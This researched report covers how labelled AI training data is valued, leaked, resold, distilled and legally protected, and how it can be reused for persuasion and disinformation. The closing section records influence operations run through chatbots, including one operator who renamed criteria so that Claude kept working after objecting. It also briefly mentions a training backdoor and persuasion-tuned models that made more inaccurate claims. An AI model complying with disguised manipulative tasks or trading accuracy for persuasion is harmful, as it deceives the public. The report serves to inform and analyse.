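Fine-tuning a chatbot on demonstrations directly teaches it to write them, whereas training with preference pairs often gives it only a reward model's scores. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on the same made-up programming examples. A small Gemini model memorised 17.6% of the examples when fine-tuned on them directly, but 0.9% when only the reward model was trained on them.

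Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs. When Pappu and colleagues did this with two other Google models, the rate went back up to between 18% and 20%. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is about twentyfold. They also found that 43 to 47% of the demonstrations a model had memorised stayed memorised after later reinforcement learning, while the model memorised under 1% of the prompts used in that stage. Barbero and colleagues did recover some reinforcement learning questions, but they didn't measure what share could be recovered, so their result doesn't contradict this finding.

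These figures are for recovering the text of the examples. Recovering the label is harder still. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated attacker the prompt and both responses and had it guess from the model's behaviour which response the annotator chose. Training the model directly on the pairs improved the attacker's guesses by 7 to 10 percentage points more on those pairs than on unseen ones. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) found that statistical tests of whether a pair was in the training data also work better against models trained this way.

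An advantage of that size is of little use to a competitor, who would already need to have both answers to the tenant and could ask another lawyer which is better. It matters more to annotators, because their choices on political questions may reveal their own views.

### What differentially private training would cost

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any single training example can affect the result. For any set of possible trained models, it requires that

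P(with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(without it) + δ

and that the same holds with the two swapped. P is the probability that training produces a model in that set, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.5 the probability can rise by a factor of about 1.6, and at ε = 5 by a factor of about 148. The standard training method caps each example's influence on every update and then adds random noise.

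With differential privacy at ε = 5, Noor and colleagues recovered none of the planted addresses and numbers in 9,600 attempts in the repetition experiment, even those that appeared 50 times. This result is stronger than the formal guarantee, which covers one record and weakens quickly when the same text appears in many. The cap on each example's influence was not enough on its own, and with Gemma-3-1B it made recovery at 50 repetitions more common.

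Private training makes models less accurate. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing scores about 33%, it lowered the Llama model's score from 79% to 47% and the larger Gemma-2-2B's from 87% to 74%. Zhang and colleagues found that private training also stopped their backdoor, but accuracy on a maths test fell from 14% to between 1.2% and 4.6%, and training needed about one and a half times as much time and memory. Even ε = 100, which in theory guarantees almost no privacy, reduced accuracy by two-thirds. These are small models, and researchers are trying to reduce the loss, but *DP-SelFT* (2026) still describes it as often substantial.

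Jiang and colleagues found that a model trained on preference pairs with standard private training picked the preferred response 55% of the time, compared with 64% for ordinary training and 50% by chance. Private training also took six times as long. They then developed a method that hides only the label. At ε = 1, it scored 63.6%, compared with 64.8% without protection, and added almost no training time. But it treats the prompts and responses as public, so it protects the lawyer's choice but not the text that the buyer paid for.

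A cheaper option is to remove the examples that a model is most likely to memorise. Borkar and colleagues predict these from the base model before fine-tuning, and removing the riskiest 1 to 10% substantially reduced memorisation with almost no loss of performance. The predictions were much better for web text than for chatbot conversations, the closest of their datasets to labelled data. In the chatbot conversations, the tenth predicted to be riskiest contained only about a third of what the models later memorised. Removing a tenth of the legal dataset would also throw away $300,000 worth of lawyers' work.

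## How labelled data is reused to train competing models

A competitor can benefit from someone else's labelled data by using a stolen copy, by buying similar material from the same vendor, or by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Nobody has publicly confirmed that a developer trained on stolen labels. American vendors sell to Chinese developers, but reports differ on how much they sell and are vague about what they sell. Distillation is common enough that researchers describe it in their own papers.

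The table shows what each route would give a rival that wanted the invented legal dataset of 100,000 preference pairs.

| | Stolen copy | Shared vendor | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rival gets | The lawyers' actual choices, perhaps with the instructions | A standard package, or new pairs made by similar methods | Another model's answers and choices, on questions the rival picks |
| What is missing | Anyone to explain, correct or extend the data | The first buyer's own examples | The lawyers |
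| Likely cost | Whatever a criminal asks, plus the legal risk | Up to about $5 million for a custom order, less for a package | A few thousand dollars in fees |
| Public evidence | No confirmed case | Press investigations, partly confirmed by Mercor | Research papers, and accusations by American developers |

### Using a stolen dataset

After the Mercor breach, Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that top training data from every major lab was now available to China. In the post, which ajing quotes, Tan valued the data in the billions and called the leak a national security issue, but he did not name any files or buyers. Wired reported in April 2026 that it was unclear whether the exposed data would help a competitor much.

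Some labelled data is made to fit one model, so it may be less useful for training a competing one. The two responses in a preference pair often come from the owner's own model. When a lawyer chooses the better of two such responses about tenants' deposits, the choice corrects a mistake that this model makes. A rival's model may make different mistakes and learn little from the correction. Well-written demonstrations and rubrics should transfer better. RL environments probably vary most in how well they transfer, since some will not run without the vendor's software.

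### What American vendors sell to Chinese developers

In August 2026 Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. According to EconoTimes, Forbes got the figure from two entrepreneurs in the labelling business, who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure covers all kinds of labelling, with no separate amount for RL environments.

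The vendors' own figures account for only part of the $500 million a year. Roko's Basilisk's *The $500M Side Door*, a newsletter article that retells the Forbes investigation, says that Chinese developers supplied about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter. Mercor took in $614 million in the whole first half, so 2% of one quarter is between $6 million and $12 million, or at most about $50 million a year. AfterQuery, a smaller vendor, has at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. That would leave about $400 million a year for Surge AI, Turing and all other vendors. Surge is large enough for that to be possible, but it does not disclose its customers.

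A lower Chinese estimate, from Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), puts the country's whole budget for core, high-end training data at 1 to 2 billion yuan, roughly $150 million to $300 million. Either figure could be wrong, or both could be roughly right if Forbes's sources counted a lot of routine labelling that Huxiu left out. I would treat $500 million only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Even at the higher figure, the average Chinese developer spends about $83 million a year with American vendors. For comparison, Hovde (2025) estimated in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* that each leading AI lab spends roughly $1 billion a year on annotation.

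The Forbes newsletter also reported that American sales teams at a machine learning conference in Seoul met Chinese developers who had brought lists of the data they wanted to buy. Tencent wanted training data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. The newsletter did not report whether anyone supplied it.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published its own investigation on 11 November. It named nine companies in connection with work for Chinese labs: Mercor, Surge AI, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. EconoTimes notes that the type of work and the strength of the evidence varied by company, so the list does not mean that all nine sold RL environments. In the most specific finding, data that ChinaTalk reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Mercor's published experiment on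 Alibaba's Qwen model is not evidence of such a sale, because anyone can download and train that model.

ChinaTalk warned that environments for cybersecurity or biology could have dangerous as well as ordinary uses, but did not establish that any vendor had sold them to a Chinese lab. It also cautioned that training on coding work does not by itself give a model the skills for cyberattacks.

It is harder to establish how much the purchases helped. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) believe that Surge sold environments to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that the environments played a large part in improving their models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Kourabi and Patel are well-connected analysts, but this is their judgement. A proper test would compare the same model trained with and without the purchased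 environments, and only the developers could run it.

### A client's own data and the vendor's standard products

None of this reporting shows that a vendor gave one customer's dataset to another. People who call the trade a sale of American labs' data often obscure this, but what the first customer has lost depends on whether the vendor passed on its dataset.

If a second developer contacts the vendor of the legal dataset, the vendor could send it a copy of the 100,000 pairs, which would almost certainly break the vendor's contract with the first buyer. It could have the same lawyers write new questions about deposits and repairs and grade them by a similar rubric. Or it could offer a package of legal tasks it had made at its own expense and already sold to three other companies.

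The investigations describe the last two kinds of sale. According to EconoTimes, Forbes wrote about standardised datasets that a vendor can offer to several buyers, and ChinaTalk said that vendors may adapt or reuse environments. Roko's Basilisk describes the ready-made dataset less carefully, as "built for one lab and then resold". It also says that vendors develop their methods on custom projects for OpenAI or Anthropic and then use them to produce a standard package. The reporting supports only the account of reused methods.

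A standard package can still pass on much of what the first developer paid for, because the lawyers and managers have learned from months of argument with that developer's staff which questions are worth asking and how to tell a careful answer from one that only sounds careful. Forbes reported that ready-made data may reduce the time Chinese labs spend testing approaches to training. The first developer would find this hard to prevent, since the lawyers will still know how to write a good rubric whatever their contracts say.

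Vendors also have a strong financial reason to sell standard products. Most of what a customer pays for custom work goes to the contractors, while a finished package costs almost nothing to resell. The newsletter therefore argues that shaming vendors will not stop the trade. That argument is probably too strong for Mercor, which could easily absorb the loss of 2% of its revenue, but losing $50 million would matter to AfterQuery.

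### The quarrel between Mercor and its competitors

In early December 2026, the founders of two competing vendors, Micro1 and Scale AI, publicly criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers, according to the Russian business site RB.RU, which cites Forbes. RB.RU reported in its headline that Mercor was accused of selling OpenAI's and Anthropic's data to China. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, confirmed that the company has Chinese clients and said they bring in less than 1% of revenue. He rejected the accusation that Mercor had helped anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

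The drop from 2% to under 1% could simply reflect growth in Mercor's other business rather than a pullback. If its annualised revenue had reached $3 billion by the end of October, as Sacra estimates, 1% would be $30 million a year, which is within the range implied by the second-quarter figure. The company also seems to be staying in the market. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* cites two people with knowledge of its plans, who said it intends to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win Chinese model developers as clients.

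Scale set out its position on 5 December in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (Fenkell, 2026). Fenkell writes that the company has long refused to train models for Chinese labs or sell them data, and has lost revenue as a result. Forbes's reporting supports this in one case, a ByteDance deal that Scale gave up in 2024 on national security grounds. Fenkell also argues that a dataset reflects the priorities of the lab that ordered it and so shows where American AI is heading. This is true of custom datasets, but much less so of packages the vendor designed itself.

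Scale has obvious reasons to make this argument. It competes with Mercor for American customers and government contracts, has sued Mercor, and lost several large clients in 2025 because they no longer trusted it with their secrets.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Those clients left because Meta had bought into the company. TBPN Digest (2025) recounts that Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale in June 2025, and that Scale's chief executive took a senior job at Meta. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave, as OpenAI did. Google had expected to pay Scale about $200 million that year.

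Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* describes the worry as leakage of strategy and technique. No one has shown that Meta received a rival's data. But a competitor could learn from Google's instructions to annotators what Google thought its chatbot did badly. Google could not practically check who at Scale was talking to whom at Meta, so it could only keep trusting Scale or go elsewhere.

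Google and OpenAI have since been customers of Mercor, which means sharing a vendor with its Chinese clients.

### How much Chinese developers rely on bought data

Nathan Lambert, who has led post-training (the stage that includes fine-tuning) at the Allen Institute for AI, visited Chinese labs in April 2026 and published an essay about them in May. He met staff at Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu, Meituan, Xiaomi and others. According to a summary by bayesiansapien (2026), Chinese researchers told him that the data on sale was fairly poor and that they were often better off making their own. Wong's *The data industry is still immature* gives the same account and adds that researchers spend much of their time building RL environments by hand, and that ByteDance and Alibaba have their own annotation teams.

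This is evidence against the view that Chinese labs depend on American data, but it does not rule out the sales. Alibaba could both employ annotators and buy coding environments from Mercor. Researchers may also know little about what their purchasing department orders, and they have some reason to emphasize their own work when an American visitor asks.

Conditions in China's data market help explain both habits. Huxiu describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through so many subcontractors that the people at the bottom received 1.5 to 3 yuan an item. Vendors would label the first 5% carefully and pad out the rest. Large buyers now train small test models with and without each supplier's data, and blacklist suppliers whose data makes no difference. A developer with that experience might well build its own data where it can and pay an American vendor for the rest.

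In a July interview with 硅谷101, a Chinese technology channel, Lambert counted the mature American expert-data industry among American labs' main advantages. If he is right, the purchases give Chinese developers some access to an advantage they lack at home. That access is limited because buyers of finished data packages get only some of the industry's products, without its experienced managers or the thousands of specialists it has on call.

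### Distillation, where a rival's model supplies the labels

Distillation lets a developer obtain labelled data without stealing it or going through a vendor. The developer collects questions, sends them to a stronger model (the teacher), throws out the bad answers and fine-tunes its own model (the student) on the rest. The teacher can also rank answers or grade them against a rubric, as an annotator would.

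Collecting answers from a strong model is very cheap. A rival might ask it 100,000 questions about tenancy, with answers of 500 words each. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word), the answers would cost about $1,300, compared with $3 million for the lawyers' time on the invented dataset.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents on the practice, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). One of the papers shows how little data a project can need. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and trained a Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. In April 2025, Alibaba's researchers described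 a larger system that used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the responses before training smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used plans written by GPT-4o to train a small model to divide programming problems among several AI agents.

The documents openly describe ordinary research, and Reuters stresses that distillation is legal and common elsewhere. They show that the practice has spread from universities to industry, and that companies sell software to automate it. They cannot show how much of any leading Chinese model came from the outputs of American models, because a developer that hid its use of a rival's model would be unlikely to describe it in a paper.

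In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had together made more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and it said the developers had gained access through resellers who spread the traffic over many accounts.

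DeepSeek's number is the smallest of these, but it may be the most interesting. Anthropic said that some of DeepSeek's requests used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against rubrics. A developer can train its own reward model on a hundred thousand or so well-chosen judgements, which is about the size of the legal dataset.

Anthropic has a stake in the matter because it wants tighter controls on Chinese AI, and outsiders cannot check its attributions without its logs. Separating distillation from ordinary use also takes judgement. Lambert found most Chinese AI developers "obsessed with Claude" for writing software, so a good deal of traffic from China must come from programmers doing their jobs. Anthropic said it relied on technical traces and on the pattern of requests (many similar prompts aimed at the same few skills). A programmer fixing bugs would not normally produce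 such a pattern, but one of the companies might if it were testing Claude against its own model.

Accounts differ on how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. According to Just Security, the Brookings Institution says distillation may partly explain how Chinese labs come close to American performance with far less computing power. China's commerce ministry said in July that many American companies had also distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

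### What a model's answers can replace

If a strong model already answers a question well, its output is a good and far cheaper substitute for an expert's demonstration. The same is true of its judgments in routine comparisons. For example, if response A misstates the law on deposits and response B gets it right, a good model will usually pick B.

The teacher's outputs can't replace expert labels on problems the teacher gets wrong, and those problems are often why developers hire experts. A rival that distils the teacher receives confidently written wrong answers to the hardest problems, and needs someone who knows the law to spot them. The student also picks up the teacher's habits, such as a tendency to answer as if every tenant lived in the United States.

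A rival also cannot see directly from a model's answers what standard was used to judge them. The developer of the legal model may have told its lawyers to prefer a reply that asks for the tenant's country first. A rival could guess this rule after reading a few hundred outputs, but would have trouble guessing one that applies only to rare cases. In an RL environment, the teacher model can supply examples of a task done well, but the student model's developer still has to build the simulated office and a grader that works.

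A rival can therefore combine distillation with human labelling. Suppose a strong model answers 90,000 of the 100,000 questions as well as the lawyers did. The rival could distil those answers for about $1,000 and pay lawyers $300,000 to answer the other 10,000, if it could tell which ones they were. Identifying them also takes legal expertise, though less of it.

The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that heavy reliance on distillation could, in the longer term, stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others to make the next breakthrough. Training the student model also still requires computing power, and a smaller student keeps only some of the teacher's skills.

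### Contracts

A contract is the simplest protection and works best against the vendor. The buyer of the legal dataset can forbid the vendor from sharing the pairs, require it to delete them after delivery and pay extra for exclusivity. A vendor that breaks the contract is easy to identify and sue, and it also risks its reputation. But a clause that covers "the data" may not cover new questions written by the same lawyers. A clause broad enough to cover those would stop the vendor from doing legal work for anyone else, and few vendors would accept that for a low price.

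Developers rely on their terms of service to guard against distillation. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's do the same unless Anthropic gives permission. These terms bind whoever opened the account. If a reseller opened it under a false name, the developer can close the account but may have no one to sue, and a judgment from an American court is hard to enforce against a company in China. Someone who buys stolen data has not agreed to the terms.

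### Trade secrets

Trade secret law applies even to people who signed no contract. In the United States, it protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Rubrics, annotators' instructions and unpublished datasets should qualify. The owner can sue anyone who uses the information knowing that someone took it improperly, so a developer that bought the legal dataset from a criminal gang would have a poor defence.

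Scale AI relied on this law when it sued Mercor and a former employee in September 2025. It alleged that, before leaving, the employee had taken more than 100 confidential documents about its customers and had tried to win one of the largest customers for Mercor. A Mercor co-founder replied that the company did not want to use Scale's secrets, that the employee had old files in a personal online drive, and that Mercor had offered to have them destroyed. By Scale's own account, the files concerned customers and strategy, so even a clear win for Scale would do little to show how the law protects labelled examples.

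Labelling companies in general could have trouble showing that they took reasonable steps to keep their information secret. A vendor that sends instructions to thousands of short-term workers will always have some difficulty persuading a judge that it kept the instructions secret. Scale also left project documents open to anyone with the link. Those documents may have had nothing to do with the files in dispute, but any defendant would bring them up.

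The law also allows reverse engineering, working out how a product was made by studying it. A developer that bought ordinary access to a rival's model and learned from its answers could argue that this was reverse engineering. The argument is weaker if the developer used fake accounts, because the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means of getting a secret.

### Copyright in labels

Copyright protects original expression, so it should cover a demonstration of several hundred words written by a lawyer. A label consisting only of "B" is too short to qualify. A collection of 100,000 such labels might have thin protection if someone used creative judgement in selecting and arranging the pairs, but a rival that copied the choices and arranged them differently could probably avoid infringement.

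*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* is the closest American case. Ross, a start-up, was building an AI search tool to compete with Westlaw, the legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. It bought training data from a labelling contractor, LegalEase, whose lawyers wrote questions with good and bad answers. They based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a case.

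In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware, Stephanos Bibas, ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. He held that a headnote can be original even if it closely follows the court's own words, because an editor chose which words to keep. He also rejected Ross's defence of fair use, which permits some copying without a licence, because Ross had used the headnotes to build a competing product and the copying could harm a potential market for AI training data.

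This reasoning would help the owner of the legal dataset. A lawyer who writes a demonstration or a rubric is largely selecting the one point in a tenancy case that matters, and the dataset is made for the market the judge had in mind. However, Ross appealed, and the Third Circuit heard argument on both originality and fair use in December 2025, so the ruling could still be narrowed or overturned. The judge also pointed out that Ross's tool was not generative AI, so a chatbot's developer could try to argue that its own case is different.

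Copyright gives almost no protection against distillation. American law requires a human author, so Anthropic has no copyright to enforce in text that Claude writes by itself.

### Export controls and the proposals to extend them

The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China but has no comparable rule for training data. The Commerce Department's interim final rule of 16 November 2026 did not change this. According to CNAS, a Washington think tank, the rule deals with remote access to computing power. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) explains how Chinese companies that cannot buy restricted Nvidia chips have been able to rent time on them in data centres abroad. The rule does not cover selling a Chinese developer a file of graded legal answers. If it works, it may make good data more attractive, since a developer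 with less computing power has more reason to use it efficiently.

*America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) argues that the government could stop the sales under existing law. The Justice Department's Data Security Program already limits bulk sales of Americans' personal data to certain countries. The program is based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict foreign transactions in an emergency. Dagher proposes that the department add a rule on "covered AI development services". The rule would list the kinds of data it covers, from experts' reasoning traces to RL environments, and name the developers that may not buy them. Officials would keep both lists up to date.

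The act exempts "informational materials", and the First Amendment protects the publication of information. Dagher therefore applies the rule to data made as a service to a customer's specification and excludes public datasets. This may avoid the legal problem, but much of what Forbes described was standard packages, which the vendor designs itself and sells privately to several buyers. These packages are neither public nor made to one customer's order, and a vendor's lawyers would certainly argue that the rule did not cover them.

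Dagher responds to the objection that data is too easy to move by arguing that vendors have only a handful of large customers, so checking who they are is practical. Existing law also pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties, from a $300 million fund, and vendors have tens of thousands of contractors who might report a forbidden sale. However, vendors hide the buyer's name from contractors, which weakens the whistleblower argument. Dagher concedes that some data would still get through but argues that making it harder to obtain is worthwhile, as it is with smuggled chips.

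Others want milder measures. Hovde, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau monitor annotation companies, including foreign investment that might give competitors access to American data. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, said that vendors must stop working for China if they want government contracts, according to People's Daily Online's *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026). That threat could work without a new export rule, because Surge has listed the US Army and Air Force among its customers and Mercor told staff in July that it had won a federal contract. In November two House committees recommended that Congress examine the sales, Fenkell reports. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced a bill on the copying of models, the Deterring American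 AI Model Theft Act, in April, according to White's *Eight Days in China*.

Sean Cai, a data consultant, told Forbes that restricting sales to Chinese customers would damage American open-source work, because only the two or three labs rich enough to build their own networks of experts could manage. His argument assumes that vendors need Chinese revenue to keep serving smaller American customers. This is implausible for Mercor, which gets 1 or 2% of its revenue from China, but it may be true of some of the smaller vendors on ChinaTalk's list.

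A more serious problem is that Chinese developers could buy elsewhere. Palazzolo reports in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* that the Australian company Appen increasingly serves them, and Kourabi and Patel report that Chinese investors are trying to set up cheaper domestic competitors to the American vendors. The experts are contractors in dozens of countries, and an American rule might not stop a lawyer in London or a doctor in Delhi from working for a vendor in Singapore. These alternative vendors are probably worse for now, given what Chinese researchers told Lambert about the data they could buy. A ban would therefore set Chinese developers back somewhat at first, but it would also give the alternative vendors more customers and more money to improve.

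## How labelled data is reused for disinformation and other harm

Propagandists, unlike competitors, who usually want labelled data for the same purpose as its owner, may use it for the opposite purpose. A dataset for training models to recognise misleading or hateful messages also contains examples that could be used to produce them. In the largest experiment on the subject, labelled conversations made open models noticeably more persuasive and slightly less accurate. However, the influence operations exposed so far seem to have relied mostly on ordinary chatbots.

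### How one label can serve opposite ends

Suppose a housing charity collects 20,000 messages from landlords to tenants, and its lawyers label each one as accurate or misleading. The charity uses them to train a detector that scores new messages and warns tenants about suspicious ones. A dishonest letting agency with the same dataset could use the same labels to deceive tenants. It could fine-tune a model on the messages labelled misleading so that the model learns to write similar ones, or use the detector's scores to choose the most misleading of several drafts.

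Some labels would help the agency much more than others. When a lawyer marks a message as misleading, the label records that the message gets the law wrong, not whether any tenant believed it. Most hate-speech datasets have the same limitation, since annotators judge whether a post is hateful, not how it affected readers. Data on how people's opinions changed after reading something is rarer and would be more useful to a manipulator.

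In 2022 Urbina and colleagues took a drug-design system that normally steered away from predicted toxicity and made it seek toxicity instead. In under six hours it generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, including known chemical-warfare agents, as the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* recounts. Nobody made any of the molecules, so the experiment showed only that the reversal was easy. The researchers published the result as a warning and withheld the operational details. Developers should consider how a predictor could be used in reverse before they release it. People have also used published safety datasets to weaken the safeguards of AI models.

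### Training chatbots to change people's minds

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments on how much more persuasive labelled data can make a chatbot. The experiments had 76,977 participants, all adults in the UK, though some people took part more than once. The researchers used 19 language models, from a very small Qwen model to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, and 707 political positions balanced between left and right.

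Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, while a conversation with the same model moved them by about 9. A month later, 36 to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

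The first experiment produced the labelled data for the later ones. Nobody had to grade the conversations, because each participant's change of opinion served as the label. The researchers then used the data in two ways:

- **As examples.** They looked for conversations that had changed someone's opinion more than that person's initial view and background would predict. They kept the top quarter and fine-tuned open models on 9,270 of them.
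- **As scores.** They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model chose one.

Only the scores clearly increased persuasiveness, adding 2.3 points to the average of 7.3 that two open Llama models reached without them, a gain of about a third. Fine-tuning on the successful conversations added almost nothing, possibly because a single person's change of opinion is a noisy measure and many of the selected conversations may have succeeded by luck.

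The table compares these methods against better prompts, larger models and a company's own training. The last column gives the change in the share of the chatbot's factual claims that a fact-checking model rated accurate.

| Change | Persuasion, in points | Accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses the replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not statistically significant | +4.9 |
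| OpenAI's own further training of GPT-4o, August 2024 to March 2025 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Prompt that asks for facts and evidence | +2.3 over a basic prompt | −16 for the newer GPT-4o, against other prompts |
| Ten times the computing power in the model's first training | +1.6 | Larger models were more accurate when their later training was the same |

The 51% gain from post-training reported in the abstract is a maximum. For proprietary models, the reward model added an average of only 0.6 points to a baseline of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies were too similar for choosing among them to make much difference.

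Chatbots were most persuasive when they made many claims that a listener could check. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, compared with fewer than ten under other prompts. Many of the additional claims were wrong, but the falsehoods themselves do not seem to have helped. When the researchers told one Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims without becoming more persuasive. Accuracy probably fell because the chatbots were making more claims than they could get right.

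The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. Opinions would move by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. About 30% of the chatbot's claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

### What the persuasion experiment means for a small operator

When used with the reward model, Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg concludes in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that very small, widely available models can match massive proprietary ones after fine-tuning.

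That wording makes the result sound easier to achieve than it was. Fine-tuning the small model brought no clear gain. The improvement came from the reward model, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service. A laptop running only the small model could not have reproduced the improvement. But open models have improved a lot since then, and an operator today could probably train one to serve as the reward model.

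A government or a well-funded party could also easily afford to collect the data. At nine minutes each, 56,283 conversations take about 8,400 hours. Paying participants an assumed $12 an hour would cost roughly $100,000, plus fees and the time they spend on questionnaires.

Getting people to talk to the chatbot would be harder, and Hackenburg and colleagues call this a critical bottleneck. The participants in their study were paid and had agreed to take part, although they could stop after two turns. Outside a study, few people would choose to spend nine minutes discussing housing policy with a stranger's chatbot.

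### GoLaxy's profiles and personas

In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to a collection of Chinese PDFs, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. They were internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that a research institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded in 2010. The collection is 399 pages long, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). *The GoLaxy Documents*, by Goldstein and Benson, makes it available as a public archive.

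In an interview with Lawfare, the two researchers explained that the documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates fake people to post online. Defense One (2025) reports that GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures, and had run campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan. A profile is also a kind of label, attached to a person, and GoLaxy could use it to decide whom to approach and what to say without training a model on it.

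GoLaxy was partly describing what it hoped to sell. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) reports that the fake accounts in the files were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. Systems that work without human operators were still mostly in testing, at GoLaxy and elsewhere in the industry.

Ohlberg also describes the large domestic market behind GoLaxy. Since a government directive in 2016, Chinese courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices have routinely paid companies to monitor online criticism of these institutions. Many of these companies also sell software for instructing paid or volunteer commenters where to post and what to say. When such a system labels a post as critical of a hospital, the label can be used both to alert the hospital's managers and to direct commenters to the post.

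Some companies in this market use language models such as DeepSeek's R1 as they are, and others build their own models on them. If these companies fine-tune the models, they have years of labelled posts to train them on. No public evidence establishes what data they use, so this use of labelled data is plausible but undocumented.

### What operators were using in 2026

Recent threat reports from AI developers mostly describe people typing requests into ordinary chatbots. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations and mentions none that trained a model on labelled data. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers Chinese and Russian operations, among others. OpenAI's later report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), covers two more operations that probably originated in China.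 The table gives some examples.

| Operation | What the AI did | How far the content spread |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister (OpenAI) | ChatGPT refused to plan it but later received a progress report to edit | No video had more than four views |
| Rybar, a Russian network (OpenAI) | ChatGPT wrote and translated posts | Posts from one prompt had between 57 and over 150,000 views |
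| American data centres and electricity prices (OpenAI) | ChatGPT wrote comments and made images | Little or no engagement |
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency (Anthropic) | Claude wrote and rewrote articles in about 20 languages | Little engagement with most of at least 8,913 articles |
| Election platform in Malaysia (Anthropic) | Claude helped build software to target voters in all 222 constituencies | No evidence that it reached real communities |
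| Fake news for rural Bangladesh (Anthropic) | Claude wrote at least 300 false stories in simple Bengali | Videos on several channels; wider reach unknown |

Operators often gave the chatbot material to work from instead of training it. In one case, people aligned with an Iranian opposition group had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and talk to his contacts as if it were him. A current chatbot can imitate someone's writing from examples in its instructions, a task that might once have called for fine-tuning.

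The closest case to the use of special labelled data is a surveillance operation. An account that Anthropic links to S2T, a commercial intelligence vendor, gave Claude social media posts in batches of about 25. For each post, Claude recorded the writer's likely location, political leaning and demographic group, with a confidence rating. The operation also had a "synthetic training corpus" containing invented social media accounts, but Anthropic does not explain what the corpus was meant to train. Anthropic banned the account while the project was still a pilot.

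A Russian operation in the Central African Republic had Claude use a rubric to score its employees' articles for political content and recommend whom to keep and whom to dismiss. When Claude objected to the political criteria, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and continued.

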